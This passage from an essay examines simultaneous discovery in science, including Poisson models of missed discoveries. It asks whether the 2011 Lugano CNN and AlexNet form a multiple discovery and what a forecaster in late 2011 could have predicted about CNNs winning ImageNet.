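| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two papers introduce the same lasting technical term in one year | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office has to decide who invented first | 0.02% |
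| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | A second success or near-success | 38% |

Michaël Bikard of the business school INSEAD instead used an algorithm to search for pairs of papers that other researchers repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. It found 10,927 such pairs in a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. This does not give a usable rate of simultaneous discovery, because the algorithm can only recognise a pair if both papers have at least five citations and at least three papers with available full text cite them together. Bikard hopes his collection will revive the research that Ogburn and Thomas began.

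The figures for major inventions and ordinary research differ more than tenfold, mainly because important problems attract more people. Proteins that several teams had worked out earned 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for those that only one team had worked out. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Merton's claim therefore looks wrong for ordinary research and about half right for major inventions. Of Potter's 190 inventions, 85 had no known second attempt of any kind, although some attempts must have gone unrecorded.

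Clancy uses the rates to estimate the chance that somebody else would eventually have found a result. If the chance of rediscovery is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody finds the result within 20 years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, which he suggests for an important idea, it falls to 12%. He thinks the discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Potter doubts that this is a great risk, because his list includes such inventions and multiples are still common in it. This is only weak evidence, though, because he did not compare those inventions with the rest of the list.

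### When two discoveries are the same

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that lists of simultaneous inventions often put different inventions under one name. For the steamboat, for example, Ogburn and Thomas name five claimants and another history that Lemley cites names eight, who built different machines over several decades. It is much easier to show that somebody would have built a steamboat than that somebody would have built Robert Fulton's design.

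The sociologist Augustine Brannigan made a related objection about Gregor Mendel. The 1922 list credits Mendel with discovering laws of heredity in 1865, and three botanists with discovering them in 1900. Brannigan argued that Mendel had been studying hybrids, and that the botanists of 1900 turned his paper into a discovery about heredity. If so, the four men did not find the same thing, and later readers made their results look more alike than they were.

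Some entries on the list group discoveries made far apart in time. One credits Blaise Pascal (1639), Colin Maclaurin (1719–20) and Friedrich Bessel (1820) with the same theorem about hexagons. That may show that mathematicians were likely to find the theorem eventually, but hardly that they were likely to find it in 1639.

Ogburn and Thomas said their most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's. They left the circulation of the blood off their list because Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey had contributed such different things. INSEAD Knowledge recounts that critics still attacked the list for being vague about what makes two discoveries the same. Lemley faced the same criticism 89 years later, when John Howells and Ron Katznelson wrote on the patent law site IPWatchdog (2011) that he had not shown that his cases were really inventions,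 or that they were simultaneous.

Two people who invented the same thing may also not have worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after examining a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter excluded such cases when he could identify them, but he kept inventors who knew only that others were trying. For many of the inventions he studied, too little evidence survives to be sure whether one inventor relied on another's work.

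### The discoveries nobody made

Even a perfect list of multiple discoveries would leave a large gap in the evidence. Merton (1963) concedes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that we know who made a discovery but usually not how many people worked on the problem and failed. He therefore thought discoveries were inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly worked out. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem, its solution might "become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Discoveries that everyone missed do not appear in the records.

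In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed how much this matters. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up for one at random. Some apples attract two or three hands and others none, though every apple is equally easy to reach. The number of hands on an apple follows, very nearly, the Poisson distribution. If possible discoveries have μ independent finders on average, the share with exactly k finders is

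P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

If the number of finders per potential discovery follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, 37% of discoveries (e⁻¹) have no finder, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more.

| Average number of finders | Nobody finds it | One finder | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
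| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If each possible discovery had an average of one finder, more than a third would never be made. A historian would have no record of those, but would see that 42% of known discoveries had more than one finder, and might conclude that discoveries are inevitable. With an average of three finders, only one in twenty possible discoveries would never be made.

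The lists allow a rough estimate of μ, the average number of finders per possible discovery. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triples divided by the number of pairs is μ/3. The 1922 list has 90 pairs and about 36 triples, so μ = 3 × 36/90, or 1.2. Merton's 264 cases include 179 pairs and 51 triples, which gives μ = 0.85. On those figures, 30 to 43% of possible discoveries would have had no finder. Historians probably notice a discovery with three finders more easily than one with two. If so, the true average is lower, and an even larger share of possible discoveries had no finder.

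The calculated share of missed discoveries depends largely on the model's assumptions. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton simulated six versions of the model, some of which allowed for researchers hearing about each other's successes and failures. All six produced the same pattern of pairs and triples, but they differed in how many discoveries nobody made. Simonton has since argued that chance is the primary cause of scientific creativity, while genius, logic and the spirit of the age mainly help or limit it.

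The model also assumes that all discoveries are equally easy to make. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries are ripe, with an average of three finders each, and the other half have an average of 0.1. Nearly half of all discoveries would still go unfound, but more than 99% of the multiples would be ripe discoveries, each of which had only a 5% chance of being missed. A multiple would then be good evidence that the discovery was close to inevitable. If all discoveries were equally likely to be found, two people making the same one would just be luck. The data on proteins favour the unequal version, since some proteins attract far more teams than others.

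Wars have come closest to testing this by separating scientists who would otherwise have read each other's work. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell 85% from their pre-war level, and the two sides' papers became less similar each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in the United States could solve, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But when Soviet mathematics became freely available, American mathematicians' output and the citations to it changed little. Clancy suggests that if history ran again, the main areas of knowledge would develop in much the same way, but many of the smaller areas that grow out of them would be different.

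### Whether DanNet and AlexNet form a multiple

Whether the discovery was simultaneous depends on what counts as the discovery. It could be that a deep CNN, trained on graphics cards using only labeled images, can beat hand-designed features in an image contest, which the Lugano group showed in 2011 and the Toronto group in 2012. It could also be that such a network can beat the best older methods by a wide margin on a million varied photographs, which only the Toronto group showed.

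In their method, AlexNet and the earlier network count as a multiple discovery. AlexNet was larger and used ReLU and dropout, but Ogburn and Thomas accepted greater differences than these. They credited both Kant and Laplace with the idea that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace's account was more scientific and came 41 years later.

The two groups were also largely independent. Krizhevsky was working on CNNs before Lugano's report came out, and he wrote his own GPU program. Lugano's wins may have encouraged the Toronto group, but that influence was much less direct than Goodyear's on Hancock, who took apart Goodyear's rubber.

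When two groups discover a method independently, we can limit how long the absence of one would have delayed it, without any theory of inevitability. If Toronto did not need Lugano's example, the world would still have had a contest-winning CNN trained on graphics cards by autumn 2012 without the Lugano group, about 14 months after the traffic-sign final. Similarly, Gray's work suggests that the telephone would have arrived at about the same time without Bell, who reached the patent office only hours before Gray.

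The limit applies if one finder had been missing, but not if both had lacked something they needed, such as CUDA. The near-coincidence is therefore good evidence that somebody would soon train a winning CNN on fast programmable cards once they were cheap, and the work in Bonn, Innsbruck and New York strengthens this conclusion. We can infer very little from the near-coincidence about how soon this would have happened without such cards.

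Only the Toronto team made the ImageNet discovery, so there is no second discovery date to put an upper limit on how long it would have taken without them. Merton would answer that it was a forestalled multiple, meaning that others would have made the discovery if the first result had not become known. This could be true, because Toronto's win ended any chance of an independent second discovery, but the lack of a rival is not evidence that the discovery was inevitable. DanNet does not count as a rival because the discovery in question is the ImageNet result, and DanNet won other contests.

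Clancy's rates suggest a delay longer than one to two years. At Clancy's 10% annual chance of discovery for an important idea, discovery would reach even odds after about six and a half years. At the 2 to 3% typical of ordinary research, reaching even odds would take 23 to 34 years. Even odds after one year would require a 50% annual chance, and even odds after two years would require 29%. The ImageNet result would have to be far more sought after than most research to justify a delay of only one to two years.

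AlexNet's win was partly the kind of discovery that Clancy considers vulnerable. Computer vision researchers already cared about the contest, but hardly any of them expected a neural network to win it. Evidence about the particular groups should count for more than averages from protein research and questionnaires, so one to two years remains the best estimate of the wait without AlexNet. But the averages make a wait of at least five years more plausible than the number of capable groups alone would suggest.

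### Finding a method and convincing a field

By the end of August 2011, the Lugano group had found the method and won three contest stages with it. Most computer vision researchers carried on as before. The argument that somebody would have found the method by 2012 is therefore correct, but it doesn't establish when the field would have changed, and that change is what people usually mean by the breakthrough.

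Merton compares science to a noisy information system in which researchers can publish a discovery that nobody takes up. A second or third discovery of the same thing gives it another chance of being noticed, so he considers the extra finders redundant but not superfluous. Mendel's paper is the best-known example, since it had little effect for 35 years until three botanists reported similar results in the same year.

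This only partly describes Lugano and Toronto. Researchers could know about Lugano's wins and still doubt that the method would work on ordinary photographs. Toronto's result removed that doubt, which repeating Lugano's wins could not have done.

The attention each group received supports the same conclusion. Hill and Stein found that teams who lose a race to publish a protein structure get 21% fewer citations than the winners, as expected when both teams have found the same thing. The Toronto group came second with the method but became much more famous than the first group. Hinton's reputation may have helped, but the simplest explanation is that most researchers saw something new in the ImageNet result.

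It is harder to say how many other results could have convinced them. Malik, at least, who was sceptical, had named ImageNet as a suitable test before anyone knew how a CNN would do on it. A network from New York or Google that won there by ten points would probably have persuaded much the same people, but a fifth Lugano win on another set of microscope images probably would not have.

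## What an observer in late 2011 could have predicted

When Malik suggested ImageNet as a test for neural networks in 2011, none had passed it. Even if one was bound to pass eventually, a well-informed person might not have been able to foresee it, since the facts that make a result nearly inevitable may be unpublished, or nobody may know yet which of them matter. September 2011 is a good date to judge from because the traffic-sign final had just taken place and AlexNet's win was still a year away.

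### What was public in September 2011

CNNs had taken the first two places among the programs in the traffic-sign final, and Lugano's had also won a contest in recognising Chinese characters. The Lugano and New York teams had written their programs separately, so the method did not seem to depend on one team's skill. Graphics cards were improving quickly, and Cireşan and colleagues had found that deeper networks read digits better than shallow ones.

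Some of the best evidence came from speech recognition. At a conference in late August, a Microsoft team presented a deep network that transcribed telephone calls with a third fewer wrong words than a good conventional system. According to *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011), the team trained its networks on more than 300 hours of speech, which took about 20 days. The project used graphics cards, and its largest network had over 66 million connections, about as many as AlexNet has weights. Frank Seide, one of the project's leaders, had hoped to cut errors by 16 to 20%, roughly what a smaller project on voice search had achieved. With a bigger network and more data, the team did much better than he had hoped.

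But Microsoft's network was not convolutional, and the title of the group's earlier paper calls its networks "pre-trained". So the result was at least as good an argument for pre-training as for Lugano's method.

The traffic-sign results were also a poor guide to how CNNs would do on ordinary photographs, because there were only 43 classes and the images were tiny. New York's network took in 32 by 32 pixels, without colour. Even a simple linear classifier got 95.68% of the images in the final right. Stallkamp and colleagues called that result "striking" in their early 2012 account, even though CNNs had beaten every other program, and warned that CNNs needed a lot of computing.

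Until 26 October 2011, when ImageNet (2011) published the results of the second ImageNet contest, an observer had the results of only one. Entries for the second had closed on 20 October.

### The narrow lead on CIFAR-10

Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, were the best available hint of how CNNs would do on ImageNet. In January 2011 the Lugano group achieved a record error rate of 19.51%, but a much simpler method had already reached 20.40%.

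Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, got that result with one layer of features and no backpropagation. Their program cuts random patches of 6 by 6 pixels out of the training images, evens out their brightness and contrast, and sorts them into groups of similar patches by a standard procedure called k-means. The average of each group is its centroid. To describe a new patch, the program measures its distance to every centroid and gives each centroid the value

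max(0, average distance − distance to this centroid)

If the distances to three centroids are 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4 and the values are 2, 0 and 0. The program repeats this at every position, adds up the values in each quarter of the image, and passes the totals to an SVM. With 4,000 centroids, the SVM receives 16,000 totals per image.

This method beat several deep networks, including a two-layer one with a 21.1% error from Krizhevsky's unpublished 2010 manuscript. In *NIPS 2010* (2010), a blogger who had seen the work at a conference that December called it "The Deep Learning Killer". Honglak Lee, one of its three authors, agreed with him that it was a blow to deep learning. Lee advised moving to larger images and more complicated datasets. This was good advice, since ImageNet offered both, but the blogger was unsure how deep networks would cope with larger images and pointed out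 that they would face much stronger competition there.

Lugano's lead over k-means was 0.89 percentage points, or 89 images out of 10,000, and it depended on shifting the training images at random. Without the shifts, Lugano's network with 100 maps per layer had an error of 28.87%, more than eight points worse than k-means, whose published procedure includes no such alterations. Shifting the images was fair, but an observer could not tell whether the lead came from the network or the shifting.

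The effect of model size was no clearer. Going from 1,600 to 4,000 centroids lowered the k-means error by 1.7 points, while Lugano's network stopped improving at 300 maps per layer, so anyone who believed in bigger models had at least as much reason to favor k-means. Lugano also soon lost its lead. By the summer of 2011, a newer method from Stanford had an error of about 18.5%. At NIPS that December, Coates and Ng reported 18.0% in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, using several layers of features, again learned without labels.

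### A forecast by Bayes' rule

Suppose that before hearing any of this news, an observer gives a CNN a 10% chance of winning the ImageNet contest within two years. Suppose also that the news is three times as likely if a CNN is going to win (60%) as if it is not (20%). Out of 1,000 such cases, a CNN wins in 100, and the news appears in 60 of those. The news also appears in 180 of the 900 cases where a CNN does not win. A CNN therefore wins in 60 of the 240 cases with the news, or 25%.

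The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the news = odds before × strength of the evidence

Here the odds go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is again 25%. The answer depends heavily on both inputs:

| Chance before the news | Evidence 1.5 times likelier | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 53% |
| 30% | 39% | 56% | 81% |

All these numbers are illustrative. A strength of three could come from counting the contest wins as 3, the speech result as 2 and the discouraging CIFAR-10 results as 1/2, then multiplying. The results on traffic signs, Chinese characters and handwritten digits should not be counted as three separate pieces of evidence, because they could all have the same explanation, that CNNs are good at small, centred images of standardised shapes. Counting each as 3 would give 27 from these results alone.

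A strength of ten is also hard to justify because a CNN could win only if somebody entered a good one. Suppose the 10% came from a 30% chance that somebody would enter one and a one-in-three chance that it would then win. Success with traffic signs mostly raises the second number. Even if it made victory certain for any good CNN, the forecast would rise only to 30%. To go higher, the observer would have needed a reason to expect a capable team to enter, and nobody seems to have announced such a plan by September 2011.

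A forecast of around 25% therefore seems reasonable, and it could well have fallen by the end of the year. If Coates and Ng's December result was only two thirds as likely if a CNN was about to win as if one was not, it would have lowered the forecast to 18%.

### Who expected what

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) came closest to explaining in advance why learned features would outperform hand-designed ones. He observed that hand-crafted programs work best on slow computers, but that faster machines can run programs with many adjustable numbers, which learning sets better than programmers can. His example was software for reading text, which used hand-built detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s and later learned everything from examples. An observer who extended this to photographs would have expected learned features to work better there too.

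Moravec was also good at predicting hardware. He estimated that the computers available to individual AI programs ran 500 million instructions a second in 1998, and that their power was doubling every year. That trend gives about 8 trillion by 2012. The peak speed of Toronto's two cards was about 3 trillion operations a second, so the trend overshot by a factor of less than three over 14 years, if one operation counts as one instruction. He expected computers powerful enough for humanlike robots to arrive in the 2020s, but he did not predict when a program would recognise objects in photographs, or that it would be a CNN.

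In January 2011, Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group made the bolder claim that their CNNs "seem to be the best adaptive image recognizers", provided there was a large enough labelled dataset. ImageNet was such a dataset, but the group did not test the claim on it. The claim has held up very well, though it was about the state of the field at the time.

In 2009 Hinton advised buying Nvidia cards, which shows that he expected neural networks to benefit from them, and by 2011 he was looking for a test that would convince sceptics. LeCun believed in CNNs throughout, but no dated forecast from him has turned up. In 2011 he and Sermanet wrote that finding the best CNN design for a task "remains mainly empirical", in a passage that Stallkamp and colleagues quote. He explained in *Helping robots see the big picture* that researchers in the 1980s had lacked the computers and the data, but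 that was after AlexNet's win.

All four were right about the direction, but the confidence of people who had believed in neural networks or faster computers for decades did not help predict the date. They would have seemed about as confident in 2005, when a forecast of success within two years would have been wrong.

Andrej Karpathy made a numerical forecast in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), after classifying 400 of the photographs himself with about 94% accuracy. He expected that programs would find it hard to get above 80% because he thought the training set was too small, though he thought 85 to 90% might be possible. He overestimated how hard it would be to improve on 80%, but Lugano and Toronto had both reached about 89% by the end of 2012, which was still within his range. In 2015, when programs had reached 95%, he added that his forecast was "way off".

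Knowing the dataset well was evidently not enough to foresee which method would win on it. Li had followed the contest as closely as anyone, yet she did not expect the 2012 result. Understanding AI, drawing on her memoir, reports that she and most of her colleagues regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". She had a baby at home and had planned to miss the announcement in Florence, but changed her mind when she saw AlexNet's score.

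### Which graph to believe

Gwern, who usually trusts trends on graphs, has asked why he and almost everyone else ignored neural networks for so long: "Were we wrong, or just unlucky?" He cannot remember any graph of their performance from the time, and wonders which graph he should have believed or, if there was none, why not.

Graphs of past progress would have been little help to an observer trying to predict in September 2011 what came next. Neural networks were clearly improving on handwritten digits, but Cireşan and colleagues already considered that problem almost solved. On CIFAR-10, the record had passed between quite different methods. Graphics cards were rapidly getting faster, but a graph of their speeds would not have shown what they could do for computer vision.

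An observer in late 2011 would have benefited most from a graph of how a CNN's error on photographs falls as the number of labelled training images rises towards a million. Nobody seems to have published one by then. Producing it would have required training large CNNs on most of ImageNet, and anyone who did that would have nearly made the discovery already. People who gave neural networks a low chance of success in 2011 were therefore partly unlucky, but the public contest and speech results were enough to show that the chance wasn't zero.

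The ImageNet contest had its own trend, but with only two years of results. AI Impacts (2020) examined it in a search for sudden jumps in technology and found that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years over the earlier trend. The best error had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, a gain of 2.4 points. A year later, AlexNet without extra training data reached 16.4%, which was 9.4 points lower. At 2.4 points a year, that is 3.9 years of progress in one year, a jump of about three years.

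Errors probably do not fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% is easier than halving an error of 2%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error and with its reciprocal. The last column of this table shows what each jump would have been if the 2011 winner had scored 26.8%, one point worse:

| What follows a straight line | Trend forecast for 2012 | Jump | Jump with a 2011 winner one point worse |
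|---|---|---|---|
| The error | 23.4% | 3 years | 6 years |
| Its logarithm | 23.6% | 4 years | 9 years |
| Its reciprocal | 23.8% | 6 years | 12 years |

A one-point difference in one year's result could thus have doubled the jump and, on one measure, pushed it past ten years. AI Impacts acknowledges this problem and calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". Its finding rules out a jump of more than ten years only if the pace between two contests was typical.

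AlexNet's jump was less than ten years, but that does not make it predictable. All three versions of the trend gave a predicted error of 23 to 24% for 2012, at least 7 points above AlexNet's. Someone who trusted the trend would have expected an error of 16.4% between 2015 and 2018. In September 2011, this trend could not yet be drawn because the second contest's results were not out.

### Other approaches that looked promising

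The traffic-sign final now looks like an obvious sign of what was coming, because we know which of the year's successes mattered. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened. One way to guard against it is to apply the same reasoning to methods that did not win.

At the beginning of 2011, Coates and colleagues claimed the best published results on both CIFAR-10 and NORB with a k-means method that was fast, simple and still improving with size. An observer who expected the record holder on small images to succeed on large ones would have predicted that k-means would win at ImageNet. The method got only 51.5% right on a newer set with 100 labelled images per class, and Coates and colleagues concluded that it works best with large labelled training sets. But ImageNet had about 1,000 per class, so this result was no reason to expect k-means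 to fail there.

The case for hand-designed features was stronger. Combined with an SVM, they had won the only ImageNet contest held so far, and many good teams were refining them. Anyone who predicted in September that they would win the second contest was right, since Fisher vectors won it six weeks later, in October. Unsupervised pre-training was supported by the speech results and by many of the leading neural network researchers. It also offered a possible way to use the enormous supply of unlabelled pictures.

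Each of these three approaches looked more promising than CNNs on at least one reasonable criterion, so a fair observer would have divided the probability among all four. The early believers also look more farsighted now because people still quote their predictions, while few remember what other researchers predicted in 1998 or 2011 for methods that later disappeared.

### Whether, when, by whom and by how much

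The near-tie between Lugano and New York is most useful for predicting whether a CNN would ever win on photographs. Two groups with different programs had each beaten every other method, so the success was unlikely to be a fluke or to depend on one programmer. An observer could reasonably have thought an eventual win more likely than not while giving it only a 25% chance within two years. If the chance stayed at 25% in every two-year period, the chance of a win within ten years would be 76%, because 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76.

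The near-tie is weaker evidence about timing, because the date also depended on when a competent group would try the method on ImageNet. An observer should have become much more confident in July 2012, when the Toronto group's dropout paper reported a network that beat the best published result on the 2010 ImageNet data. If that news was 30 times more likely if a CNN was about to win than if not, it would have raised even December's 18% estimate to 87%. So a careful reader could have predicted the win about three months ahead.

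Close competition made it harder to predict who would win. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* (2011) lists two Lugano entries just ahead of New York's best, so Schmidhuber's claim to first and second place and the organisers' ranking of New York as the second-best team were both correct. Most observers would have picked one of these two groups to win on photographs. Toronto would have been an odd choice, since k-means had just beaten Krizhevsky's network on CIFAR-10.

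The size of the gain was the hardest part to predict, and simultaneous discovery does not help with it at all. An observer could only have looked at how much neural networks had reduced errors elsewhere:

| Precedent in 2011 | Reduction in errors | Same reduction from ImageNet's 28.2% |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, against k-means | 4% | 27% |
| Telephone speech, against the conventional system | 33% | 19% |
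| Traffic signs, against the best program without a neural network | 86% | 4% |

AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than the 2012 runner-up without extra training data, and 41% fewer with it. The speech result would have been the best guide to the size of this improvement, but nobody in late 2011 had a good reason to prefer it to the two vision results. Even Seide, who knew his own speech system and the voice-search result, had guessed little more than half the improvement his system achieved.
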